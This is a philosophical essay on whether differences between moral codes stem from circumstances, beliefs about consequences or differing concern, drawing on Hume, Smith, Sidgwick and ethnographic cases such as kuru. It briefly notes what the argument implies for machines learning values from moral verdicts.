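# Whether Beliefs About Consequences Explain the Differences Between Moral Codes, and What Follows for Learning Human Values

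## The claim and its parts

A moral code is the set of rules and verdicts about right and wrong that people in a society generally accept at a given time. A verdict is a judgement that a particular action is right, wrong or permitted. A moral code is "morality" in the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes from the normative sense. Describing a code does not imply endorsing it.

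Moral codes differ between countries and between centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists polygamy, arranged marriage, suicide as a requirement of honour and severe punishment for blasphemy among the practices that clash with outlooks common in the United States. According to an old explanation, most such differences come from differences in how actions affect people's welfare, in how well people foresee those effects, or in how much they care about them. If so, two peoples with opposed codes may have more in common than their moral judgments suggest. How much more depends on which of these three factors accounts for the differences, because only the second concerns beliefs.

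The Greek historian Herodotus describes a famous pair of opposed moral codes in the third book of his *Histories*. Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court how much he would have to pay them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers. They answered that no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead fathers, how much they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. Herodotus concluded that custom rules everybody. But he did not record either group's reasons, so the story does not show why they disagreed. They may have valued different things, or they may both have wanted to honour their fathers but held different beliefs about what happens to a dead man when his sons burn or eat him.

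The South Fore of Papua New Guinea had a similar practice, eating their dead relatives until the middle of the twentieth century. Whitfield, Pako and colleagues (2008) describe their reasons in *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru*. Worms would eat a buried body and maggots would eat one left on a platform, and the Fore thought it much better for people who had loved the dead person to eat it. They also believed that eating the body helped the dead person's souls on their way to the land of the ancestors and kept the dangerous pollution of rotting flesh safely inside the women who ate it. Someone who believed all this could approve of the practice out of ordinary love for the dead and concern for the family's safety.

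The practice also spread kuru, a fatal disease of the brain, and neighbouring peoples responded differently. According to Whitfield, Pako and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru*, the Keiagana, the Kanite and several other groups to the north and west at first ate those who had died of kuru, then concluded that the disease was contagious and stopped. The South Fore blamed sorcery and carried on. Most of the North Fore at first ate their kuru dead but later came to believe that kuru was contagious and the practice dangerous. Judgements of the practice therefore changed along with beliefs about its consequences, even within one people. The evidence has two weaknesses. It rests on interviews, held decades afterwards, with old people who had taken part or looked on as children, and government officials and missionaries were also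 pressing the northern villages to give up the practice. Whitfield and colleagues still judge that the villagers' own earlier decision did more than anything else to reduce transmission.

### Derived and fundamental disagreement

A moral disagreement is derived if it would end once both sides agreed on the non-moral facts, and fundamental if it would remain. The American philosopher Richard Brandt (1967) illustrated the difference in *Ethical Relativism* with two groups, one that approves of children killing their parents at a certain stage of feebleness and one that strongly disapproves. Suppose the approving group thinks the killing is necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife. Then both groups might already accept the principle that children should treat a parent in whatever way the parent's long-run welfare requires, and their disagreement would be about the afterlife.

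Rachels (1999) gives a plainer version in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*. He imagines a hungry society whose members refuse to eat cows because they believe that human souls pass into animals after death, so a cow may be someone's grandmother. People elsewhere agree that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, but they don't believe the cow is her.

Both definitions depend on what would happen if both sides fully agreed about the facts, and no two societies have ever been in that position. Calling a real disagreement derived or fundamental is therefore an inference, and it requires first establishing that both sides are judging the same act. Brandt thought this was difficult (is theft the same act where people have a different system of property?). These definitions also set a weaker test for fundamental disagreement than some philosophers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's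 *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reserves "radical" for disagreements that would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for, free of bias and poor reasoning as well as ignorance. Two landowners who know all the same facts about a land tax might still disagree because one of them would have to pay it. Their disagreement is fundamental as defined here, since no further fact would settle it, but it might disappear if the one who pays could set his own interest aside.

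### Circumstances, foresight and concern

The best-known form of this old explanation comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. His *Methods of Ethics* traces the discrepancies between moral codes to differences in the effects of actions on happiness, or in people's "foresight of, or concern for, such effects". The quoted phrase combines foresight and concern, which should be treated separately.

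Circumstances are the conditions of a society, such as scarcity, law and trade, that determine what effects an action has there. Rachels uses them to explain infanticide among the Inuit. Mothers nursed each child for four years or more, and a mother on the move could carry only one baby in her parka. Girls were killed more often because men did the hunting that fed the family, and because so many hunters died young that women would have far outnumbered men if equal numbers of boys and girls had survived infancy. Families looked for someone to adopt the child before they considered killing it. If Rachels has the facts right, Inuit parents cared about their children as other parents do and understood what they were doing, but faced choices that people in richer places do not.

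When two codes differ because of circumstances, it is doubtful that the two sides disagree. Each could accept the other's verdict as correct for the other's conditions. The same Stanford entry on disagreement points out that two societies' verdicts on polygamy are compatible if each tacitly means "here, among us", and that both might then follow from a more basic principle that everyone accepts.

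Foresight is the extent to which people recognize an action's effects. The kuru case is an example of a difference in foresight. The infection passed from the dead to the living in the same way on both sides of the language boundary, but people on one side had worked out that eating the dead could give them the disease.

Concern is the weight people give to an effect they know about, or to the people it falls on. Sidgwick wrote that people in earlier ages often failed to see what their conduct did to others, but that they also often saw it more or less and felt little or no concern. He blamed the imperfection of early codes at least as much on defective sympathy as on defective intelligence.

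Of these, only foresight is a matter of belief. A difference in circumstances is a difference in the world, which people on both sides may have perceived accurately. A difference in concern is a difference in values, as when two people see the same injury to the same victim and only one of them minds. Anyone who cites Sidgwick to show that moral disagreement is mostly disagreement about facts leaves out concern, which comes at the end of his sentence. Even if his explanation were true of every moral code, a great deal of fundamental disagreement could remain, all of it due to differences in concern.

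Foresight and concern can be hard to tell apart. A farmer who gives no weight to his animals' pain may lack concern, knowing that they feel it and not minding, or he may mistakenly believe that they feel nothing. The definition includes the words "once they know of it" because a farmer with the mistaken belief might be appalled to learn the truth. The philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar line between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he held that science can normally settle the disputed beliefs, which often helps, but that people who agree completely on the facts may still disagree in attitude.

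### A formula

A simple formula keeps the parts separate. Let the judged value of an act be

$$J_S(a) = \sum_{o} p_S(o \mid a) \sum_{i} w_S(i)\, g_i(o)$$

Here *S* is a society, *a* is a kind of act, such as lending at interest, and *J* is the overall value that people in *S* put on the act. The outer sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* of the act, and the inner sum runs over the people *i* whom the act affects. The term *p*<sub>S</sub>(*o* | *a*) is the probability that people in *S* assign to outcome *o* if the act is done. The term *g*<sub>i</sub>(*o*) is what person *i* gains in that outcome compared with what would have happened without the act, with a loss counted as a negative gain. The term *w*<sub>S</sub>(*i*) is the weight that people in *S* give to person *i*, where 1 is full weight and 0 is none. People in *S* allow the act if *J* is positive and forbid it if *J* is negative.

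In this formula, *w* represents concern. Foresight is how closely *p* matches the true probability, *q*<sub>S</sub>(*o* | *a*). Circumstances determine *q*. The formula does not include *q*, so an act's real effects influence the verdict only through what people believe about them. A change in circumstances that nobody notices therefore leaves the code unchanged.

Nobody supposes that people work this sum out. Sidgwick claimed that people's rules roughly match the effects of conduct, and he was careful not to claim that they ordinarily infer its rightness from its advantages. The formula also simplifies by treating a gain as the same size whoever is judging. A people who prize honour over comfort will rank some gains differently from their neighbours, which is also a difference of concern. To represent it, *w* would have to depend on the kind of gain as well as on the person.

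A harder problem is that some moral views do not fit the formula. David Wong, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral relativism* (1998), reports a standard reply to the claim that differing beliefs and conditions explain moral diversity. The reply is that they explain some of it, but not disputes over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing an innocent person to save a hundred. The formula can account for the disputes about animals and the foetus, which are at least partly about who gets weight and how much. But it does not easily account for someone who gives all hundred and one people full weight, so that the sum favours the sacrifice, and still refuses because they object to the act itself. If many moral rules are like this, no version of the old explanation will cover them.

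### Lending at interest in four societies

The following example is invented, though Sidgwick also used the case of lending at interest, which he borrowed from the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart. Suppose loans at interest come in two kinds. A loan to someone in distress, who borrows to get through a bad winter and cannot easily repay, leaves the borrower worse off by 10. A commercial loan, to someone who buys stock and sells it at a profit, leaves the borrower better off by 4. The units are arbitrary, and we count only effects on the borrower to keep the arithmetic short. The believed probabilities in the formula are then the shares of loans that people think are of each kind in their society.

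In society A, 80% of loans go to people in distress, and everyone knows it. The judged value of lending is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 4 = −7.2, so A forbids it. In society B, trade flourishes and only 10% of loans go to people in distress. The value is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 4 = +2.6, so B allows lending. Society C has the same loans as B, but its people believe they have A's, perhaps because of old stories about moneylenders. They arrive at −7.2 and so forbid lending. Society D has the same loans as A, and its people know it, but they give a distressed borrower a weight of 0.05. The value is 0.8 × 0.05 × (−10) + 0.2 × 4 = +0.4, so D allows lending.

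| Society | True share of distress loans | Believed share | Weight on distressed borrowers | Judged value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 1 | −7.2 | forbids |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1 | +2.6 | allows |
| C | 10% | 80% | 1 | −7.2 | forbids |
| D | 80% | 80% | 0.05 | +0.4 | allows |

B and D give the same verdict for different reasons, and so do A and C. A, B and C have identical values, although their codes conflict. D has different values from the other three, but its code is word for word the same as B's.

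If everyone in all four societies learned the true share of distress loans in each society, C would lift its ban, because its judged value of lending would rise from −7.2 to +2.6. Its disagreement with B was therefore derived. A and B would keep their opposite codes, because each was already right about its own loans, but a traveller from A would approve of lending in B. Since A gives every borrower full weight, it would accept lending at home only once distress loans fell below about 29% of the total, which growth in trade could bring about without anyone revising a value. D would keep its code, because its people already knew about the harm, and they would still allow the same loans that people in A condemn. That disagreement is fundamental, and it would end only if D's weight on distressed borrowers rose above 0.1.

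The difference between B and D shows only when both judge the same case and distress loans make up between about 29% and 89% of the total. In that range, B forbids lending and D allows it. Both allow lending below that range and forbid it above, since even D's small weight then adds up to more than the commercial gains.

A verdict can also survive correction when the beliefs behind it were false. Suppose a fifth society has D's loans and D's low weight, but its people wrongly believe that only 10% of their loans are distress loans. They judge lending at +3.55. When they learn the truth, they change their view of the effects considerably and the figure drops to +0.4, but their verdict stays the same. An observer who saw the rule hold steady might conclude that the facts had never been in dispute.

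A machine that has only the verdicts cannot tell A from C or B from D, and no number of further verdicts of the same kind will reveal C's mistake or D's indifference to people in distress. If it treats the verdicts as values, it will learn C's mistake as a principle and count D's indifference as agreement with B.

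## From Hume to Sidgwick, 1751 to 1907

Sidgwick's explanation grew out of a dispute over whether anyone is born knowing right from wrong. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), argued that nobody is. He thought it would be hard to name a moral rule that people accept as generally and readily as "What is, is". Collier (2013), in *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity*, quotes Locke's examples: whole nations, some of them highly civilised, that left children in the fields to die of hunger or be eaten by wild beasts, and places where people killed or abandoned their parents at a certain age without remorse. Locke's argument required only that these peoples felt no guilt, and he did not ask whether they had reasons like those of Brandt's imagined people, who kill their parents for the sake of the afterlife.

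### Hume's *A Dialogue*

In *A Dialogue* (1751), Hume asked how such parents would have defended themselves. The work is a conversation between a narrator and his friend Palamedes, who describes a country called Fourli. Its most admired citizen, Alcheic, has married his sister, courted a male student with the approval of good society, and killed his own child. He has also joined twenty or thirty others in stabbing to death a friend who had once saved his life, and then hanged himself. The narrator refuses to believe that such a people exists. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the Athenians, except for the stabbing, which is based on the murder of Julius Caesar.

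The narrator retaliates with a portrait of the French as an Athenian would see them. In it, the French boast of seducing their friends' wives, glory in obeying a king who may ruin or imprison them, and will kill a close friend over a joke. Palamedes accepts both portraits and thinks they show that fashion, custom and law are the main foundation of all moral judgement. The narrator answers that the Rhine and the Rhone rise in the same mountains and obey the same gravity, but one flows north and the other south because the ground slopes differently. Collier cites a letter in which Hume says he tried to refute the sceptic with all the force he had, so the narrator evidently speaks for Hume.

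Hume says that an Athenian father who killed his newborn would say he did it out of love. The child would inherit his poverty, which he considers a greater evil than death, and a newborn can neither dread nor feel death. The ancients saw no other way to recover public liberty from a tyrant whose power put him above the law, so they praised those who killed tyrants. Hume thought duelling absurd and barbarous, but its defenders said that it made people polite, and duellists prided themselves on courage and fidelity, which everyone admires. On suicide, an Athenian would agree that people ought to refrain if the gods have forbidden it, and a Frenchman would agree that death is better than pain and disgrace if God has allowed it.

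Tyrannicide is the clearest of these cases. Hume says outright that the ancients would have changed their minds if someone had proved to them how much harm assassination does. If he was right, the disagreement derived from different beliefs about consequences, but he had no evidence for this claim.

The defence of infanticide is weaker than it looks. Hume cites only one passage of Plutarch for it, and he wrote the father's speech himself. Earlier in the dialogue, Alcheic gives a different reason for killing his child, saying that he was not so well off at the time and that his friends advised it. Both a father who wants to spare his child a life of poverty and one who wants to avoid the expense will approve of infanticide, but only the first is thinking of the child's welfare. Even he may differ from a modern parent in more than his circumstances and beliefs, because he thinks no life at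 all is better than a life of poverty. Someone could expect all the same hardships for the child and still think the life worth living.

Hume held that people praise a quality only because it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. Moral differences then arise mainly because people may disagree about how useful something is, or because their circumstances may make it more useful in one place than in another. War, for example, raises the value of courage. Luxury that would ruin a Swiss encourages industry in a Frenchman or an Englishman, so Hume thought we should not expect the same sentiments or laws in Berne as in London or Paris. More than a century later, Sidgwick described the same two sources as differences in foresight and in circumstances.

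He also admitted that the useful and the agreeable can conflict, which fits his case less well. Where men and women mix freely, as they did in France, company is more pleasant and adultery more common. The Greeks kept women apart and had less pleasant company and less adultery. Hume thought the useful and the agreeable were both good but hard to reconcile, and he was not surprised that nations lean too far toward one or the other. Suppose that free mixing adds 5 units of good through pleasant company and removes 4 by reducing domestic trust. A people who weigh both effects equally will allow it, since 5 − 4 = 1. A people who give domestic trust 1.5 times the weight will forbid it, since 5 − 6 = −1. Their disagreement is fundamental, because neither has any fact to learn from the other. Collier accepts that Hume's theory makes some disagreements of this sort inevitable, but he describes them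 as different rankings of values that everyone shares. The difference between these descriptions is partly verbal, but anyone who wants to predict what the two peoples will decide once they know the facts needs to know how each ranks the values, as well as which values they share.

At the end Palamedes asks about Diogenes and Pascal. Diogenes wanted complete independence, indulged himself in public and believed that the soul dies. Pascal cultivated a sense of his own dependence, refused even innocent pleasures in private and despised this life in comparison with the next. People admired both. The narrator replies that an experiment that works in air will not always work in a vacuum, and that nobody can say what will please people once religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm takes hold of them.

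This exempts a great deal, since Palamedes has just said that modern religion prescribes a rule for every action, word and thought. Hume may not have needed the exemption. When he discusses suicide, he treats the wishes of the gods as another thing Athenians and Frenchmen hold different beliefs about, and he could have treated Pascal's austerity the same way.

*Universal Moral Standards and the Problem of Cultural Relativism* (2013) sorts the disagreements in the dialogue into four kinds: those where one side is wrong, those where the shared principles are too imprecise to choose between several reasonable views, those over morally indifferent matters of taste, and those caused by "artificial" sentiments like Pascal's. The article finds Hume's argument against relativism sound in all four. But relativism can be false even if many disagreements would survive full information, and more facts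 could be expected to bring the two sides together only where one of them is wrong.

Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, is less satisfied with Hume. He imagines a more persistent Palamedes who grew up on the Rhine, where people bathe their infants in the river. This Palamedes learns that people on the Rhone drown theirs. It would not comfort him to hear that they also reason from what is useful and agreeable. He would begin to suspect that he condemns drowning only because of where he was born. Sagar is right that Hume has no answer to this worry. But the worry is about what justifies a moral verdict, and Hume's account of why verdicts differ could be true whether or not anyone can answer it.

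### Smith on utility and custom

Hume's friend Adam Smith agreed that moral approval and usefulness go together, but he denied that the approval usually comes from noticing the usefulness. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he wrote that nature seems to have fitted people's sentiments to the convenience of individuals and of society so well that, on the strictest examination, they approve only of qualities that are useful or agreeable. He thought that seeing this usefulness strengthens their approval but is not its "first or principal source". As Sagar explains, Smith thought that people judge someone's conduct by imagining themselves in that person's situation and seeing whether they would feel the same way. A close match between a society's rules and its welfare therefore does not prove that people accept the rules for the sake of welfare.

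Later in the book Smith used the same Athenian practice as Hume to show what custom can do. He supposed that infanticide began among people so poor that a parent often could not feed both himself and a child. He compared such a parent to someone fleeing an enemy he cannot resist, who throws down an infant because it slows him and because keeping it would only mean dying with it. The later Greeks were in no such danger and exposed children for convenience. By then the custom was so old that they no longer saw anything terrible in it, and even their philosophers defended it with "far-fetched considerations of public utility". Smith complained that Aristotle thought magistrates should often encourage it and that even the humane Plato agreed.

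Hume and Smith disagree about how much an Athenian's reasons would explain. The father in Hume's example approves of infanticide because of his reasons, whereas Smith's philosophers approve because of custom and find their reasons afterwards. If Smith is right, refuting the argument from public utility might only have led Aristotle to look for another, and an interviewer who recorded the first argument would have wrongly classed the disagreement as derived. To find out who is right, one would have to see whether people change their verdicts when their reasons are refuted. Smith had no evidence of that kind, and his account of how the practice began is a guess.

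He thought that custom could corrupt particular practices in this way but never general conduct, because no society could last a moment if people usually treated each other as the Greeks treated exposed infants. Sagar doubts that particular practices can be separated so neatly from general conduct. Infanticide in Athens was bound up with beliefs about the family, death and the duties of citizens.

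Smith also thought that people in constant danger of hunger have little attention to spare for anyone else's suffering, and that only those who are fairly comfortable can feel much for others. He drew this from travellers' tales about North America, some of which Sagar calls dubious. If he was right, hardship can change a moral code both by altering what an act does and by lowering the weight people give to those it hurts.

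### Stewart's three examples

Sidgwick took most of his examples of differences between countries from Dugald Stewart, whom he cited as an opponent of utilitarianism, the view that right action is whatever produces the greatest happiness overall. He pointed out that even Stewart stressed how much moral judgements vary with people's physical circumstances, degree of civilisation, and knowledge or capacity. According to Stewart, the South Sea Islanders regarded theft as a very minor offence because they needed little or no labour to live, so a thief presumably took little that his victim could not easily replace. People condemned lending at interest where commerce was undeveloped, because the lender profited from his neighbours' hardship, as in the invented society A. People justified private killing, or judged it very leniently, where the law did not reliably punish crime.

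In all three examples, the moral differences come from differences in circumstances. Nobody in them holds a false belief about what theft, lending or revenge does in their own society. Stewart listed unequal knowledge among the causes of moral diversity, but none of the examples Sidgwick borrowed depends on it, so they give little support to the view that moral disagreements are really disagreements about facts.

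A reviewer of Stewart in the *Monthly Repository* of January 1829 hinted that only some of Stewart's facts deserved belief. The reviewer added that even if all of them were true, the philosophers Stewart was attacking had always been willing to allow for such causes. Both sides could therefore accept every example and still disagree about where moral judgements come from.

### Sidgwick's correlation

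Sidgwick published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and revised it for the rest of his life. The standard edition, the seventh, appeared in 1907, after his death. In the part on differences between codes, he wanted to show that someone who starts from ordinary morality, which he called the morality of common sense, can move naturally to utilitarianism. He compared this to a practical art moving from trained instinct and rules of thumb to methods that apply the conclusions of science.

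His comparison of codes is the last in a series of observations that he asked readers to weigh together. Considerations of happiness support the ordinary moral rules in outline, and the exceptions people generally make to them. They explain some of the anomalies in common sense, help to settle what a vague rule requires, match the order of importance people give to different duties, and decide between duties that conflict. When two people interpret a rule differently, each argues that his own version is more useful, even if he also calls the rule self-evident. When opinion within one country is sharply divided, there are usually strong utilitarian reasons on both sides. Finally, the discrepancies between moral codes are "for the most part strikingly correlated" with differences in circumstances, foresight and concern.

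Six sections later, Sidgwick writes that the discrepancies correspond "at least to a great extent" to these differences, and that few people who have studied the subject will deny "a certain degree of correlation". This is weaker than his earlier claim of a striking correlation, and he offers no count of codes to support either.

Sidgwick used the name unconscious utilitarianism for the hypothesis that common moral rules broadly follow effects on happiness, although people do not derive the rules from those effects. He applied it to differences within a single society as well as between societies. For example, people expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest. They hardly expect complete candour from a diplomat, and they do not expect a tradesman to point out the defects of his goods. Sidgwick thought that in each case the virtue does more good, or at least seems to, in one position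 than in another.

Sidgwick also applied the hypothesis to history. He thought that as people came to understand consequences more fully and exactly, their moral codes moved closer to what a perfectly enlightened utilitarian would recommend. He said that growing sympathy had also caused progress, which Stewart had overlooked, and gave the moral development that took place under Christianity as a familiar example.

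### Rules that nobody inferred

Sidgwick denied that people have always, or even ordinarily, reached their moral rules by working out which conduct is beneficial. If they had, the link between the rules and happiness should have been clearer to people the further back one looks, but he found the reverse. He called utilitarianism "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality". Aristotle, for example, observed that the Greeks restricted the virtue of courage to dangers in war. A modern reader can explain this by the frequency of invasions and by how far each citizen's happiness depended on the survival of his state, but the explanation never occurred to Aristotle. Earlier still, people seem to have admired a fine character as directly as they admired any other beauty, and to have kept strict customs for fear that the gods would punish anyone who broke them.

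This denial limits what we can infer from the correlation. Suppose people dislike an act because it once caused great suffering, but they learned the dislike from their parents and never formed a belief about the reason for it. Their rule follows the act's effects, as Sidgwick says, but their verdict does not rest on any belief about those effects, and correcting such beliefs might not change it. Unconscious utilitarianism therefore leaves open whether a disagreement is derived. Two codes could follow the effects of conduct very closely even if the people who hold them would keep any rule even after learning that it no longer did any good.

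Sidgwick knew that people's moral verdicts often conflict with their beliefs about consequences. He observed that people think many things right that they would not think expedient if they had not first judged them right. He allowed that a deeper study of consequences would often remove the conflict, but said that nobody could know in advance how often.

To explain how rules could follow effects that nobody had calculated, he accepted a hypothesis popular at the time as part of the truth. On this hypothesis, people come by association to dislike the kinds of actions that cause them pain or alarm, and they feel a weaker dislike when the pain falls on relatives or companions. Fear of other people's resentment, of the chief's anger and eventually of the gods' anger adds to the restraint. A general sympathy with other people's pain, weak at first, blends with these feelings. Since the members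 of a society have similar natures and live in similar conditions, they come to dislike similar things. They also copy one another's dislikes and teach them to their children, until nobody remembers where the feelings came from.

Competition between communities would remove some harmful rules, because a people whose morals endangered its survival would tend to die out, along with its morals. Sidgwick gave two reasons for not relying on this. Bad morals were only one of many disadvantages a community could have, and probably not the most important unless they were very bad. A code could also preserve a community perfectly while leaving its members less happy than they might have been.

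### Why codes fall short

He therefore expected ordinary morality to go wrong, for several reasons. People sympathise with far fewer beings than their actions affect. They know little about what causes what, so they trace a harm to the wrong source and forbid the wrong thing, much as the South Fore blamed kuru on sorcery. Where respect for rank is strong, they may approve of whatever pleases their superiors. False religions distort their judgement, and religious teachers with unusual sensibilities may pass their private aversions on to their followers. Rules also outlive the conditions that made them useful, especially when conditions change fast. He added that onlookers often sympathise with the impulse behind an action as well as with those who suffer from it, as when they share an injured man's anger and approve of his revenge.

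Sidgwick did not ask which of these faults better information would cure. For the main ones the answers are roughly these:

| Cause of mismatch | Would agreement on the non-moral facts remove it? |
|---|---|
| Narrow sympathy | No, if people already know whom they hurt |
| Poor knowledge of causes | Yes, if people keep the rule because of the effects they believe in |
| Deference to rank | Not while people still want to please their superiors |
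| False religion | Yes, if the rule rests on a belief about what a god wants or will do |
| Unusual sensibilities of religious teachers | Only if followers trust the teacher because of some factual belief about him |
| Rules that have outlived their use | Only if people still keep the rule for the sake of its effects |

The "if" in the second row matters because of what Sidgwick said about inference. People who forbade something by mistake may have taught their children to find it disgusting, and the children's disgust does not depend on the mistake.

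He concluded that a utilitarian could not adopt common morality as it stood and would have to revise it thoroughly. The codes of other ages and countries plainly contain rules that reduce happiness, so he thought his own country's code probably did too, though habit kept people from noticing.

### Could anything refute it?

Sidgwick makes so many allowances that it is hard to think of a rule he could not explain. A moral code may reflect the real effects of conduct, effects that people wrongly believe in, or effects on the few people they care about. When a rule reflects none of these, he says, it is often an exaggeration of some useful sentiment, an extension of it by a mistaken analogy, or a survival from a time when it was useful. He can also appeal to rank and religion. Hume had allowed for chance as well, since he could see no reason why the Romans thought dancing disgraceful while the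 Greeks were continually singing and dancing.

Suppose an act has one possible outcome that people would welcome and another that they would regret. In the previous section's formula, a theorist who is free to choose the believed probabilities *p* can make the judged value *J* positive or negative by moving probability from one outcome to the other. If the act helps some people and hurts others, he can do the same by changing only the weights *w*. So if he infers *p* and *w* from the verdict itself, he can fit any moral code, and the fit is no evidence for his theory.

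Sidgwick came close to doing this when he discussed sexual morality, which condemned many acts whose immediate effect was pleasure. He said that this apparent exception would, on closer examination, lend important support to his argument. Victorian opinion was much harsher on unchaste women than on unchaste men, although Sidgwick thought that by ordinary standards the man was usually more to blame, because he acted more deliberately and did the persuading. He explained that society had a greater interest in the chastity of women, since family life would suffer if fathers could not feel secure in their affection for their children. He attributed the leniency of "men of the world" toward unchaste men to different beliefs about the consequences. He even defended the vagueness of the rules, arguing that the feeling behind them had to be strong and far-reaching to be effective but did not need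 a precise boundary.

An obvious alternative explanation for the double standard is that men had more say over the rules and gave less weight to women's happiness. Sidgwick could have used this explanation, because narrow sympathy is on his own list. He argued that shaming unchaste women did good by keeping them apart from other women, but he did not count the harm to the women who were shamed. If he had attributed the double standard to narrow sympathy, it would have become an example of mismatch, and his hypothesis would have survived just as well. Because the hypothesis would survive either way, the double standard cannot be evidence for it.

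The best reply is that each allowance is a claim about causes, which someone can check without looking at the verdict. If circumstances matter, codes should change when a people's way of life changes, and peoples in similar conditions should have similar codes even if they have never met. If foresight matters, people who discover an unsuspected harm should turn against the practice, as the northern neighbours of the South Fore did. If a rule is a survival, there should be signs that it once did some good, and it should be older than the change that made it useless. Sidgwick claimed a correlation, and his claim would fail if people's circumstances, beliefs and sympathies, each measured independently, did not help predict what they forbid.

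That saves the claim but not Sidgwick's argument for it. He said he could add many more examples, but examples picked because they fit cannot show how often codes follow effects. The evidence behind the examples was also thin. Hume made up his Athenian's answer, Smith guessed how infanticide began, and Sidgwick took his example of the South Sea Islanders from Stewart. Collier concludes that sceptics have yet to find a case of moral diversity that resists Hume's approach. That conclusion is less impressive because he counts different rankings of the same values as agreement about values, which leaves it unclear what a resistant case would look like.

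### Utilitarianism and its rivals

Even if the correlation is real, it may not favour utilitarianism, since Smith and Stewart accepted much the same facts and rejected the theory. Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick often observed that common sense takes some account of consequences and wrongly concluded that it judges only by them. Sidgwick overlooked a moderate kind of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their consequences. The British philosopher W. D. Ross later developed such a view, in which we have duties to keep promises and tell the truth that only a large enough benefit can outweigh.

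Hurka's examples against Sidgwick are effective. Sidgwick thought the duty to compensate people we have harmed follows simply from the duty to promote happiness. If it did, it would not matter whether you compensated the person you had harmed or gave an equal benefit to a stranger, and most people think it does matter. Sidgwick also noted that common sense permits lying to an invalid for his own good, and inferred that only a calculation of good and bad effects can decide when lying is allowed. But people generally approve of such a lie only when the gain is large.

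In terms of the formula, a utilitarian people allow an act whenever *J* is above zero. A people who object to lying as such allow a lie only when *J* is above some threshold *T*, which measures how strongly they object. If *T* is 10, they reject a lie that does 3 units of good and accept one that does 50. Both peoples allow a lie more readily the more good it does, so both codes are correlated with effects on happiness. The two peoples disagree only about lies whose net benefit is between 0 and 10, and Sidgwick's comparison of codes contains no such examples.

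In his defence, Sidgwick never rested utilitarianism on the correlation alone. He argued separately that its basic principles are self-evident. He also did not want common morality to match utilitarianism exactly. A perfect match would have been "almost fatal" to the theory's practical claims, since adopting it would then have made no difference to what anyone did. He further observed that people turn to usefulness when their rules are vague or conflict, but a follower of Ross, who also weighs benefits against other duties, can accept that too. So Sidgwick was not trying to prove too much from the correlation, but the correlation still does not favour utilitarianism over Ross's theory.

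If every society had the same *T* for lying, differences between their rules about lying would still come from circumstances, foresight and concern for the people affected. But *T* may itself vary. Suppose one people has a threshold of 10 and another a threshold of 30, and both agree about all the effects of a certain lie and give everyone full weight. If the lie does 20 units of good, the first people will allow it and the second will forbid it. Both codes depend on consequences, so a correlation between codes and consequences would not show that this disagreement is fundamental.

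### Whether sympathy is a matter of belief

Sidgwick partly credits moral progress to the growth of sympathy, which is a growth of concern and so looks like a change in values rather than in beliefs. Arguably, though, sympathy is partly a way of noticing things. Sidgwick wrote of an average person's "sensitiveness" to the feelings of others, and someone who becomes more sensitive will see distress that he used to overlook. Some of what looks like growing concern would then be growing knowledge. A slave owner who comes to recognise how much a slave grieves for a child the owner has sold has learned a fact, even if he did not learn it from an argument. But Sidgwick treated foresight and concern as separate, so he cannot have thought that better perception explained all of the growth in sympathy.

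Sidgwick had another answer, based on one of the principles he considered self-evident. As Hurka quotes it, the principle binds each person to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller or harder to know or bring about. If that principle is true, people with narrow sympathies are making a mistake, and they come closer to the truth as their sympathies widen. But the mistake is a moral one, and information about who suffers would not by itself correct it. Hurka doubts that the principle is as secure as Sidgwick believed. Most people would accept that they ought to promote others' good if other things are equal, but that is too weak to support utilitarianism, and far fewer accept Sidgwick's stricter principle.

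Sidgwick blamed the faults of earlier codes on poor sympathy at least as much as on poor intelligence. If he was right, better information alone would have corrected at most about half of them. Smith thought people must be fairly comfortable before they can feel much for others. If so, a code could become gentler as a country grew richer, even if no one learned anything new about whom the old rules had hurt.

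## Fieldwork and the search for disagreement that facts do not explain, 1906 to 1959

In 1906 the American sociologist William Graham Sumner published *Folkways*, a long survey of customs with chapters on cannibalism, incest, blood revenge and child sacrifice. He used "folkways" for a people's customary ways of doing things, and "mores" for folkways that people also come to think are right and necessary for the welfare of their society. Sumner headed one chapter with the claim that the mores "can make anything right and prevent condemnation of anything".

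In *The Mores of the Present and the Future*, Sumner wrote that people can hardly criticise their mores, because they grow up inside them and the mores are their "law of right". Tilley's *Cultural Relativism* (2000) counts Sumner among the leading cultural relativists, who hold that a moral judgement may be valid for some cultures but never for everyone.

Sumner was less clear about why people think the customary way is right. Tufts (1907), in a *Review of Folkways by William Graham Sumner*, noticed that he gave more than one answer. Sumner wrote in one place that tradition "is its own warrant", and elsewhere that folkways carry the authority of ancestral ghosts and that ideas of right and duty may have first developed out of the fear of ghosts. Suppose one family keeps a burial custom because they expect a dead grandfather to make them ill if they drop it. They would lose their reason for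 the custom if they stopped believing in ghosts. Their neighbours keep the same custom because it is the custom, and nothing they could learn about ghosts would change their minds. An outsider who objects to the custom has a derived disagreement with the family and possibly a fundamental one with the neighbours. Sumner's claim about the power of the mores is true of both households, so we cannot use it to tell how common either kind of disagreement is.

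### Westermarck's causes

In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), the Finnish philosopher and sociologist Edward Westermarck did try to separate the causes of moral disagreement. He asked whether the variety of moral judgements disproves that they are objectively true or false, and answered that it depends on the cause of the variety. If two peoples disagree because they live in different conditions or believe different things, there may still be one moral truth that both would accept if they had the same information. If they feel differently about the same facts, he thought there could be no such truth.

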